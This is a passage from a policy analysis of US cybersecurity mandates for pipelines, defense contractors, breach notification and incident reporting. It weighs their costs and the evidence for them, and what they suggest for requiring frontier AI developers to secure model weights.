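Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services authorized as secure through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets stricter requirements for services whose failure would do more harm. As more companies applied, the program fell behind, and some agencies used unauthorized services to avoid the delay. A slow approval process can therefore reduce security by pushing users toward unchecked products. The risk would be greater with AI, because a model that waits a year for approval may be out of date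 by then.

The pipeline rules show how a government can fix a rule it wrote in a hurry. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies along parts of the East Coast. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, which GAO found left out important protective measures. TSA issued its first binding directive that month. Its requirements included having operators of critical pipelines compare their practices with the guidelines and report the gaps. A second directive in July required specific protections, a plan for responding to attacks and a yearly review of system design.

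Operators found the second directive too rigid and its deadlines too short. TSA had also sent it to them privately and restricted its publication. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), this hindered outside oversight and cooperation within the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* reports that TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, a number the agency called unprecedented.

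In July 2022, TSA replaced the directive with one that set security outcomes and required operators to submit a plan showing how they would achieve them (TSA, 2022). Two months earlier, it had relaxed the reporting rule by giving operators 24 hours to report an incident and narrowing what counted as an incident.

Critics of regulation can cite the 380 requests, and supporters can note that TSA had no reports of a directive disrupting a pipeline's operations. Both facts are consistent with a rule that suited many sites poorly but let operators ask for exceptions, so it caused paperwork more than stoppages. TSA also rewrote the rule in only about a year, far less time than the chemical program took to update its guidance. But this record doesn't show whether fewer attacks on pipelines succeeded.

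TSA has been slower to update its own plans. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* describes a 2010 federal plan for responding to pipeline incidents. In November 2024, TSA was still revising it to reflect changes such as new cyber threats.

### What breach notification laws did to identity theft

The best statistical evidence concerns a milder mandate, which requires companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Every US state now has such a law. These laws generally let companies decide how much security to have, but they make a breach more expensive and embarrassing, which should encourage companies to prevent one. Because the states passed their laws at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

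The obvious measure, the number of breaches, does not work. Many breaches become public only because the law requires it, so the recorded number rises after a law takes effect even if companies become safer. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, counted complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission instead. They had figures for all 50 states in 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had a law. In simplified form, they estimated

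log(complaints) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors

"Law" is 1 if the state had a notification law in that period and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as one always having more fraud than another. The period effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. The other factors include unemployment, income and complaints about other kinds of fraud. After these adjustments, β measures the change that came with the law.

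The published estimate is a fall of 6.1 percent. The estimate in an earlier draft was 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, so the effect was probably real but could have been quite small.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the 6.1 percent fall as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the cases with a known origin. If the laws affected only thefts caused by breaches, those thefts would have fallen by at least 17 percent. The laws may therefore have worked better against the thefts they targeted than the overall figure suggests.

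States might have passed laws because identity theft was already rising there, which would distort the comparison. In the draft, Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner. News about a law could also lead more victims to complain, which would hide part of the law's benefit. They adjusted for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft, and the result held.

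How the laws worked matters more for AI. Complaints could fall even if no company improved its security, because people who receive a warning can cancel their cards or block new loans in their name. The draft offers some support for this explanation. The effect was clearest about a year after a law took effect and had faded by 18 months, which looks more like a temporary rise in public caution than a lasting investment in security. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

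Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual provisions of these laws on identity theft. He used synthetic control, a method that compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states whose identity theft figures had followed the same path before adoption. The difference between the two after adoption is the estimated effect of the provision.

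| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| The company must notify a state regulator | About 10 percent fewer |
| The duty to notify also applies to encrypted data | About 10 percent fewer |
| The company must notify the people affected, or they can sue | About 3 to 5 percent fewer for each |
| The company must notify people even when the risk is low | About 5 percent more |

The first result suggests that notifying a regulator can do more good than publicity alone, although states that required it may also have strengthened consumer protection in other ways. The last result is surprising, because a warning about a harmless breach should not cause identity theft. Kesari treats it as a sign that laws meant to punish companies through bad publicity may backfire. It could also reflect more reporting rather than more theft, since people who receive a warning may check their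 accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Other research casts doubt on the idea that companies improve their security to protect their reputations. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in Home Depot's revenue after the retailer disclosed a large breach. Home Depot is a single company, and shoppers may care less about security than business customers do, but Romanosky and colleagues give a similar example. The owner of TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 percent.

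In *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, Vaaler (2023) tested whether the laws reduced the number and size of breaches and concluded that they did not. Vaaler's possible explanations include weak incentives to invest and companies insuring themselves against the risk instead. The result may differ from those of the other two studies partly because of the choice of measure, since counts of known breaches have the flaw that Romanosky and colleagues warned about.

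### Insurance claims under the UK's Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closer to testing security measures themselves. It certifies organizations that adopt five groups of basic technical controls, such as installing security updates promptly. The ordinary certificate relies on a self-assessment that an outside body verifies, and the "Plus" version adds independent tests. The scheme is voluntary for most organizations, although some customers require it by contract.

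The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024), written for the British government, found that organizations certified under the scheme made 80 percent fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2024) later reported that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make a claim. Comparing customers with the same policy is sensible because differences in coverage could also affect how many claims they make.

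But organizations that seek a certificate may already be more careful. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations, less than 1 percent, were certified in February 2024. Such a small group could easily be unusual. Suppose 1 in 100 careful organizations makes a claim each year, compared with 6 in 100 careless ones. If every certified organization is careful, but only a fifth of the others are, the uncertified group will average 5 claims per 100. The certified group would then make 80 percent fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing.

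The certificate probably has some effect. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study which found that the controls dealt with 99 percent of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them. This is evidence that the controls can work when applied properly, but not that certification makes more organizations apply them. In the evaluation's survey, certified organizations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. Among organizations that used the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, only 8 percent had noticed fewer incidents since they began, 35 percent had not, and the rest found it too hard to say.

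A randomized trial could settle much of this. The government could offer free certification to a random selection of small companies and compare their later insurance claims with those of small companies that weren't offered it. Both groups would then contain similar proportions of careful and careless companies.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

Some failures in other industries would be easier to avoid with AI companies. Sixty investigators were far too few for a million health organizations, but the same number could send 12 to each of about five frontier developers, so officials would not have to rely on questionnaires and cheap scans. A regulator would also have less reason to excuse a rich developer from a thorough risk assessment than to excuse a small medical practice, although smaller AI companies might still struggle to complete one.

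Outdated guidance would be a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for chemical plants, because AI companies change their systems and face new attacks much faster. An expiry date can force an agency to revise its rules, but it can also end a program. TSA can renew and rewrite its pipeline directives each year, whereas the chemical program needed Congress to extend it and ended when its authority ran out. An AI law could give the regulator permanent powers and make only its technical requirements expire.

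Research on disclosure suggests that reporting to a regulator works better than public embarrassment, and a regulator could also warn other developers. But part of the benefit of notification laws probably came from customers who protected themselves after a warning. Nobody can cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen card, so a law that only required AI companies to disclose thefts would not provide that benefit.

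The biggest difference between these industries and AI is who attacks them. Most identity thieves will move on if a target is too difficult, while an intelligence service that wants a particular model can keep trying for years and needs only one flaw that the rules did not cover. The five Cyber Essentials controls target common, low-skill attacks, roughly the bottom of RAND's scale. Nuclear plants and contractors with classified data must prepare for much more capable attackers, but they publish little about how well their defenses work.

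The experience of other industries therefore gives some support to a law that requires basic precautions, such as those several developers skipped in their 2026 model tests, and proper checks that companies take them. There is very little evidence that a law alone would stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

Theft statistics are unlikely to show whether a mandatory standard has made AI developers more secure. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, and a new law halves that risk. The chance of a decade without a theft would be about 8 percent without the law and 28 percent with it. Ten years without a theft would therefore be only modest evidence that the law worked, even if every theft were detected. Repeated trial attacks would give a faster answer. If government testers reached the weights in eight of ten attempts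 before the law and three of ten afterwards, Congress would have better evidence within a year or two than other industries have produced in decades.

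## What security requirements cost and how the burden has been argued

An effective security standard can still cost more than it is worth, or fall on companies that can't afford it. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and hurt American competitiveness. Critics of regulation tend to raise these objections together, but the problems need different remedies. A grant can pay for new equipment, for example, but not make up for the time researchers lose waiting for permission to run an experiment.

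### Money, speed, barriers and paperwork

Frontier developers do not publish detailed security budgets, so estimates of what they would have to spend are rough. In a 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected that 5 to 10 percent of its employees would need to work on security or related tasks to stop most attackers other than sophisticated state hackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3. At a company with 4,000 employees, that would be 200 to 400 people. If each cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be $100 million to $200 million a year, not counting equipment.

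Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent $15 billion a year would then pay $5 billion, at least 25 times as much as in the SL3 example. Neither the SL3 nor the SL5 figure comes from an actual budget, and a comparable figure for SL4 is hard to find.

A developer may worry more about slower research than about the financial cost of security. Gekker and colleagues estimated how many years each security level would take to reach, but not how much research would slow in the meantime. As a rough estimate, if security procedures took half an hour of each researcher's eight-hour day, a team of 1,000 would lose the work of about 60 people. The real delay could be smaller, because researchers often have to wait for computing power anyway, or larger, if a missing approval left expensive chips idle.

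Small firms have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost, and they sometimes pay more in total. The Pentagon estimated that the simplest yearly self-assessment under its contractor rules would cost a small firm nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000, according to DefenseScoop, a defense news site. Startups that want to become frontier developers are smaller than the large companies already there. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it entered the frontier tier. The proposal did not specify where that tier would begin or who would pay for compliance, so it is unclear whether it would protect innovation or the existing leaders.

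Paperwork takes up the time of people who could be improving defenses. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains that a utility may have to report a single incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, has said that security chiefs at its member banks spend 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance and examiners. That figure overstates the time the rules add, because some of the work would be necessary without a regulator. AI developers have fewer regulators than banks, but the EU, California and New York have already given them three different deadlines for reporting incidents.

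### The American argument since 2012

Congress came closest to a general mandate in 2012. Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed that the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for the most important privately owned systems, such as power grids and water plants. They argued that an attack on these systems could kill people and that their owners had not done enough voluntarily to protect them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, replied that federal standards would be expensive, go out of date and make companies focus on compliance rather than security. Senator John McCain and other Republicans preferred a bill on information sharing.

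In July the sponsors gave way and made the standards voluntary, offering companies that met them protection from some lawsuits. Opponents still expected regulators to make the standards compulsory later. The revised bill won 52 votes in August and 51 in November, short of the 60 it needed to advance.

President Obama then issued an executive order in February 2013 telling NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry, which NIST published a year later. The framework lists results, such as detecting intrusions quickly, and lets each company decide how to achieve them. Congress later passed the 2015 information-sharing law, which addressed the part of the problem both sides were willing to take on. The fear that voluntary standards would become mandatory had some basis, since President Trump made the framework compulsory in 2017, though only for federal agencies.

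The Biden administration endorsed mandates in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It said voluntary measures had brought real improvements but called the overall results "inadequate and inconsistent", and argued that the market often put companies that invested in security at a disadvantage. It also promised to align overlapping rules. Without a new law, however, agencies had to interpret existing ones broadly. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to inspections of public water systems, three states and two industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October 2023.

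In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration moved back toward lighter regulation and promised to reduce the burden of compliance, but it has kept some mandates. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting a coming rule on incident reporting into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Both administrations therefore accepted that duplicate rules waste money, and a government could remove the duplication without deciding how much security to require.

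### Defense contractors who graded themselves

The rules for defense contractors provide the most complete record of these costs. Many contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is too sensitive to publish but not secret enough to classify. Since the end of 2017, their contracts have required them to protect it with 110 measures from a NIST standard. But for eight years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

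Official checks were rare. By October 2024, the Defense Department's own assessors had examined 357 companies, including its major contractors. About 80,000 contractors need to meet the NIST standard, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, so the assessors had examined fewer than 1 in 200 of them.

In 2022, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. Ten companies are too few to estimate a national failure rate reliably, and a company can violate a 110-part standard without being highly vulnerable to attack. But if 30 percent of contractors had been fully compliant, a random sample of ten would have had less than a 3 percent chance of including none of them, so either compliance was rare or the auditors had picked unusually weak companies.

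The department had already announced a remedy in 2019, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), to move away from what it called "self-attestation". The first version drew about 750 public comments and complaints about its cost and complexity, so the department simplified it. The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), has three levels:

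| Level | Contractors it covers | Security measures | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with less sensitive contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Those with controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Those in high-priority programs that face skilled attackers | 134 | The Defense Department, every three years |

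A contractor at Level 2 can pass conditionally with 88 of 110 points, or 80 percent, if it fixes the remaining problems within 180 days. The department began adding the requirements to contracts in November 2025 and planned to start requiring outside assessments at Level 2 a year later, seven years after it announced the program.

### What CMMC costs a small supplier

The official estimate for the whole program is about $4.0 billion a year, according to GAO, or $4.2 billion if future costs are discounted less. The estimates for individual companies cover different things:

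| Cost | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly self-assessment at Level 1, small company | Nearly $6,000 | Defense Department |
| First outside assessment at Level 2, small company | About $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor | Defense Department |
| Total cost of compliance, small company | Up to about $594,000 | Small Business Administration |
| Yearly compliance budget, average contractor surveyed | $155,204 | CyberSheath, a compliance vendor |

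The Small Business Administration's total is much higher than the Defense Department's $102,000, mainly because the Defense Department left out the cost of the security measures themselves, reasoning that contractors should already have paid for those by the end of 2017. That is the right way to count what the new program adds, but a company that never bought the equipment still has to pay for it. In the Small Business Administration's total, the assessor's fee is only about 5 percent and the whole assessment about 17 percent, while most of the money goes to security that an earlier rule already required.

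CSIS points out that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of outside assessments with the cost of the security work itself. Postponing the assessments saves a compliant contractor about $102,000 at most. A contractor that has ignored the rule could save almost six times as much, because without an assessment it can put off the security work too.

Small suppliers also have complaints that better estimates would not resolve. Large contractors have demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that do not need sensitive information, in case those subcontractors receive some later. Companies with fixed-price contracts have to recover the cost through future bids. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it earns anything, which gives established contractors with compliant networks an advantage. CSIS does not report how many suppliers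 have left the defense market for these reasons, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Assessors were scarce too, and a company that cannot find one loses contracts however good its security is. In late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organizations with 633 certified assessors. If all 80,000 contractors at Level 2 needed an outside assessment every three years, each organization would have to complete about 290 a year. Some contractors would have been allowed to assess themselves, but GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) urged the department to address outside factors that could impede the program.

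### The July 2026 pause

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the requirement for outside assessments four months before it was due to begin. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government still makes spot checks. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) welcomed the suspension and said the program imposed "costly bureaucratic burdens" on small contractors. But Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

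SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for companies' views. Just over half supported the pause, a modest majority given that it saves companies money. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reforming the program (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

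A survey of 302 contractors, reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026), suggests why outside checks matter. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, still far below the 88 needed for a conditional pass. Over the same period, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 percent. The survey took place in May, before the pause, so the pause did not cause this fall. The approaching assessments may have, since companies that expect an inspection have reason to check their own claims more carefully.

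In the same survey, 90 percent of contractors favored a legal minimum for security, and 77 percent said their compliance budgets were about right or more than enough. These answers make the program look more affordable than its critics claim, but the survey could not include companies that had already given up defense work, and CyberSheath, which paid for the survey, sells compliance services.

Cost is a much weaker objection for frontier developers. Even $594,000 is about 0.3 percent of the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The objection could still apply to their suppliers, because a developer that had to prove its security to a regulator might demand the same proof from every small contractor it uses, as the large defense companies did.

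### How definitions delayed the 2022 incident reporting law

In March 2022, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The law requires operators of important services to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers, and no company has to report under it until CISA has done so.

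CISA's April 2024 proposal covered 316,244 organizations, of which 310,855 were small, according to CRN's report *CISA*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA expected 210,525 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government. Industry's share averages only about $400 a year per organization. The government's share averages about $5,700 per report, so unnecessary reports would also be expensive for CISA.

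In *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service report, Jaikaran (2024) compares the combined cost with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. The rule would cover its cost if it prevented about 0.05 percent of such losses each year. But organizations file incident reports after an attack, so the reports prevent losses only if CISA turns them into warnings that other organizations use in time.

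Companies objected more to the definitions in CISA's proposed incident reporting rule than to its cost. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, they thought the rule covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. They also complained that CISA had done little to align it with other rules and would collect sensitive information from victims.

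CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final incident reporting rule and decided to consult industry again. *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed the meetings from spring to June 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on November 10, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The draft is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October article from the law firm Wiley, lists which companies and incidents the rule covers among the issues still open to lobbying.

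Deciding whom to cover would be easier in an AI law, because there are so few frontier developers. Defining an incident could still be difficult, and Khan sees the same danger in the term "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's proposal. For instance, it might be unclear whether the law covers a case in which an outsider used an unreleased model through a contractor's account but never accessed its weights. Congress could limit the delay by defining one clear case in the law, such as unauthorized copying of weights, and requiring reports of it from the first day. The regulator could then take longer to decide the doubtful cases.

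### Whether strict rules would hand the lead to China

Opponents of strict rules argue that China's developers would not have to obey them and would catch up while American companies spent time on compliance. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Supporters of strict security reply that theft would help China catch up much faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the weights and the research behind it.

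Both arguments concern the same quantity, the length of the lead, so a simple calculation can compare them. Suppose American developers are L months ahead. A security rule slows their research by a share s, and reduces the yearly chance of a theft that would wipe out the lead by d. Each year the rule costs 12 × s months of the lead and saves d × L months on average. It therefore protects the lead if

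12 × s < d × L

As a hypothetical example, if the lead over China were eight months and a rule cut the yearly chance of a theft that would erase it from 20 to 10 percent, the rule would save an average of 0.8 months of lead a year. It would be worth having if it slowed research by less than about 7 percent. A 5 percent slowdown would lose 0.6 months a year, while a 10 percent slowdown would lose 1.2 months, so the rule would help China.

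Basic precautions, such as monitoring a test environment properly, should slow research very little, so the argument that security requirements help China catch up barely applies to them. The argument is much stronger against the isolated facilities and travel limits that SL5 may require, especially if they apply to every researcher. It is also stronger when the lead over China is short, because China would gain less from theft and a smaller slowdown could erase the lead.

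The calculation probably overstates, in one respect, how much slowdown security rules can justify. A thief who copies the weights gets today's model but not necessarily the skill to build the next one, so the victim may keep part of its lead. If a theft erased only half of the lead, the acceptable slowdown would also fall by half. China can also shorten the lead through distillation, which rules about storing weights do not prevent. But the formula covers only the race between the two countries, not the harm that criminals or a hostile state could do with a stolen model. Someone who fears that harm could accept a larger slowdown.

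### Ways to lighten the burden

Exempting small companies is the simplest way to reduce the burden, but other provisions often bring them back under the rules. CISA's proposed reporting rule has a size threshold, yet 98 percent of the organizations it covers are small because it also covers many kinds of organization regardless of size. An exemption can also excuse companies whose security matters. CSIS notes that weapons data stolen from a small business does as much damage as data stolen from a large one, and the same is true of a dangerous model stolen from a startup. A better exemption would excuse small AI developers from some reports and audits but still require them to protect the weights of any dangerous model.

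Tiered requirements, such as CMMC's levels, are meant to match the burden to the risk. Large contractors undermined that aim by demanding Level 2 from suppliers that only needed Level 1. An AI law could prevent the same problem by letting a developer satisfy the regulator without certifying suppliers that have no access to its weights or internal systems.

The amount of material a company has to protect may affect its costs more than its tier does. CSIS warns that labeling too much data as sensitive brings systems and employees into an assessment unnecessarily. A developer can keep its weights in a small, closely guarded part of its network and leave most of the company outside it, but it can't do this with research secrets, which are in chat messages and people's memories. A rule that covered those secrets as strictly as weights would apply to almost every employee and would probably slow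 research far more than a rule for weights alone.

Outcome-based rules let a company avoid measures that do not suit its systems. They also spare the regulator some rewriting. Khan points out that before a federal agency changes binding requirements, it must announce the change, invite comments and give its reasons. A rule that named a particular encryption method could be out of date before that process ended. But under outcome-based rules, small companies may have to hire consultants to learn what would satisfy an inspector. A regulator could therefore offer small developers an optional checklist, with compliance guaranteed if they follow it, and let large developers choose how to prove they have achieved the required outcome.

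Regulators can reduce paperwork by accepting one another's checks, so that a company prepares the same evidence only once. The Defense Department already does this by letting contractors use cloud services that meet a FedRAMP standard or its equivalent. The 2022 reporting law also lets CISA excuse a company that has sent substantially similar information to another agency, if the two agencies have agreed to share it. But more duplication may be coming. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that rules for contractors across the government were nearly finished, with NIST standards and a 72-hour deadline much like the Defense Department's.

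Regulators can recognize each other's facts more easily than each other's judgments. Two regulators can use the same list of people with access to the weights, or the same results from a trial attack, even if one asks whether a company's security is adequate and the other asks whether the company kept its promises. If they also had to accept each other's verdicts, companies would go to the most lenient regulator first. The payment card scanners that passed a shop with known flaws show how much the choice of examiner can matter.

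Public money is the only one of these remedies that pays for security without weakening the requirement or the checks on it. CSIS suggests ten-year loans for small defense contractors, which the government could forgive if the contractors met performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC. The Small Business Administration's figure of $594,000, spread over ten years without interest, would come to about $59,000 a year, well below what the average contractor in the CyberSheath survey already spends.

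Frontier developers do not need that kind of help to reach SL3, and a government that provided it would mostly save their shareholders money. Support makes more sense for a startup that crosses a legal threshold before it has much revenue, and for defenses against state attackers, because those defenses mainly protect the public. In the earlier worked example, taxpayers could cover the full $468 million that stronger security added to the company's expected costs, and the public would still benefit overall.

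## Can government monitor AI companies competently and be trusted to?

Public money can pay for stronger security, but someone still has to check that a company has built it and that it works. Officials who do this from inside a company must be able to find weaknesses that its own engineers missed, and their access gives them considerable power over it. The civilian agencies that might do this are either very small or have recently lost many of their staff. Events in 2026 have also given AI companies reasons to worry about how officials might use their power.

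### Money, staff and legal authority

CAISI already tests frontier models, so it is an obvious candidate to monitor AI companies. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director lasted a few days in April and the next resigned within months, so the head of NIST is filling in.

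IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, even if the center buys no computing time. A loan raised the budget to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, but that year ended in September.

| Budget for CAISI | Per year |
|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million |
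| 2026 fiscal year, including the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill to write CAISI into law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of its work | $26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its tasks related to AI readiness in the AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| Estimate by Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million |

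IFP says the $26 million version could not actively protect AI companies' intellectual property from security threats, so the president's request probably could not either. IFP's estimates also do not include stationing officials inside companies. At IFP's rate, a team of 20 at each of five developers would cost another $35 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

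The center's small size is a bigger concern than its skill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people in Washington rate its technical staff among the best there. But CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately. Finding flaws in a model is also different work from finding an intruder in a network.

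CAISI also has no power to enter a company. No law sets out its current duties, and no developer or agency has to act on its findings. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would make the center permanent but leave its work largely unchanged. The bill would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study what further authority the center needs (House Science Committee, 2026).

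CISA is far larger, but its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. More people left in early 2026. The agency has had no confirmed director since the Biden administration, and industry leaders and local officials have complained of "reduced responsiveness and support", according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

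The administration's plans for CISA conflict. The secretary of homeland security wants to recruit about 600 people, while the 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. Even if all 600 arrived and nobody else left, CISA would be about 300 people short of its size in January 2025. In September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI companies that want the government to vet their own staff might also face delays.

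Nobody has measured how much the cuts have harmed CISA's work. Five House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, writing that little was known about this (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). One sign of trouble is that CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, although the agency is supposed to defend the systems such a model could attack.

The NSA is arguably the most competent of the three against foreign intelligence services, and it largely escaped the staff cuts. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because most of its work is secret.

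### What EINSTEIN caught and missed

The government has long run network sensors on its own systems. EINSTEIN, officially the National Cybersecurity Protection System, compares traffic entering and leaving civilian federal agencies with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) concluded that the system was "partially, but not fully" meeting its objectives.

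The auditors checked the signatures against 489 publicly known flaws from 2014 in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office. The signatures covered 29 of those flaws, or 6 percent, according to Softpedia's *Government audit shames EINSTEIN, DHS's nationwide firewall*. One reason was that the software the Department of Homeland Security used to manage its signatures could not record which publicly listed flaw each one addressed. Defense One's *US Homeland Security's $6B Firewall Has More Than a Few Frightening Blind Spots* (2016) reported that EINSTEIN also did not check web traffic for malicious content.

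EINSTEIN could have caught more or less than 6 percent of attacks, because attackers use some flaws much more often than others. A system that covered the 29 most popular flaws would catch more than 6 percent. The department replied that its newest version, EINSTEIN 3A, could block attacks as well as detect them, and could use classified information that commercial products lacked (quoted in FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings*, 2016). A test based on public flaws could not measure the value of that classified information.

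The audit is almost eleven years old, so it is weak evidence of how good the sensors are today. But EINSTEIN also missed the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, because no signature existed for it. In that attack, Russian hackers entered several federal agencies through a tampered software update.

Another of GAO's findings may matter more for AI companies. EINSTEIN could not detect departures from a network's normal behavior, and a defender would need to detect one to notice someone copying terabytes of model weights. A copy of the system GAO audited would therefore protect AI companies poorly. A developer could run its own sensors that learn what normal traffic looks like, and the government could supply secret signatures to load into them. This would use what the government knows without relying on its ability to run the equipment.

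### Central files of weaknesses

If officials collected inspectors' notes on every developer, the collection would itself become a target. From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to a similar collection, the CISA system that stored chemical plants' vulnerability assessments, their site security plans, and the names of people they had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that investigators found no evidence of data theft, but the agency could not rule it out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people.

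The intruder got in through a product from the software company Ivanti. CISA already knew that Ivanti's products had flaws, because it had ordered other federal agencies to deal with them only four days earlier. It also still held the plants' secrets, although it had lost the right to inspect the plants the year before. CISA's letter to affected plants (2024) is dated June 20, almost five months after the break-in. An AI company would want to know much sooner that someone might have read a list of its weaknesses.

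CISA's security came under criticism again in May 2026. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) demanded answers after access keys to some of the agency's cloud systems appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

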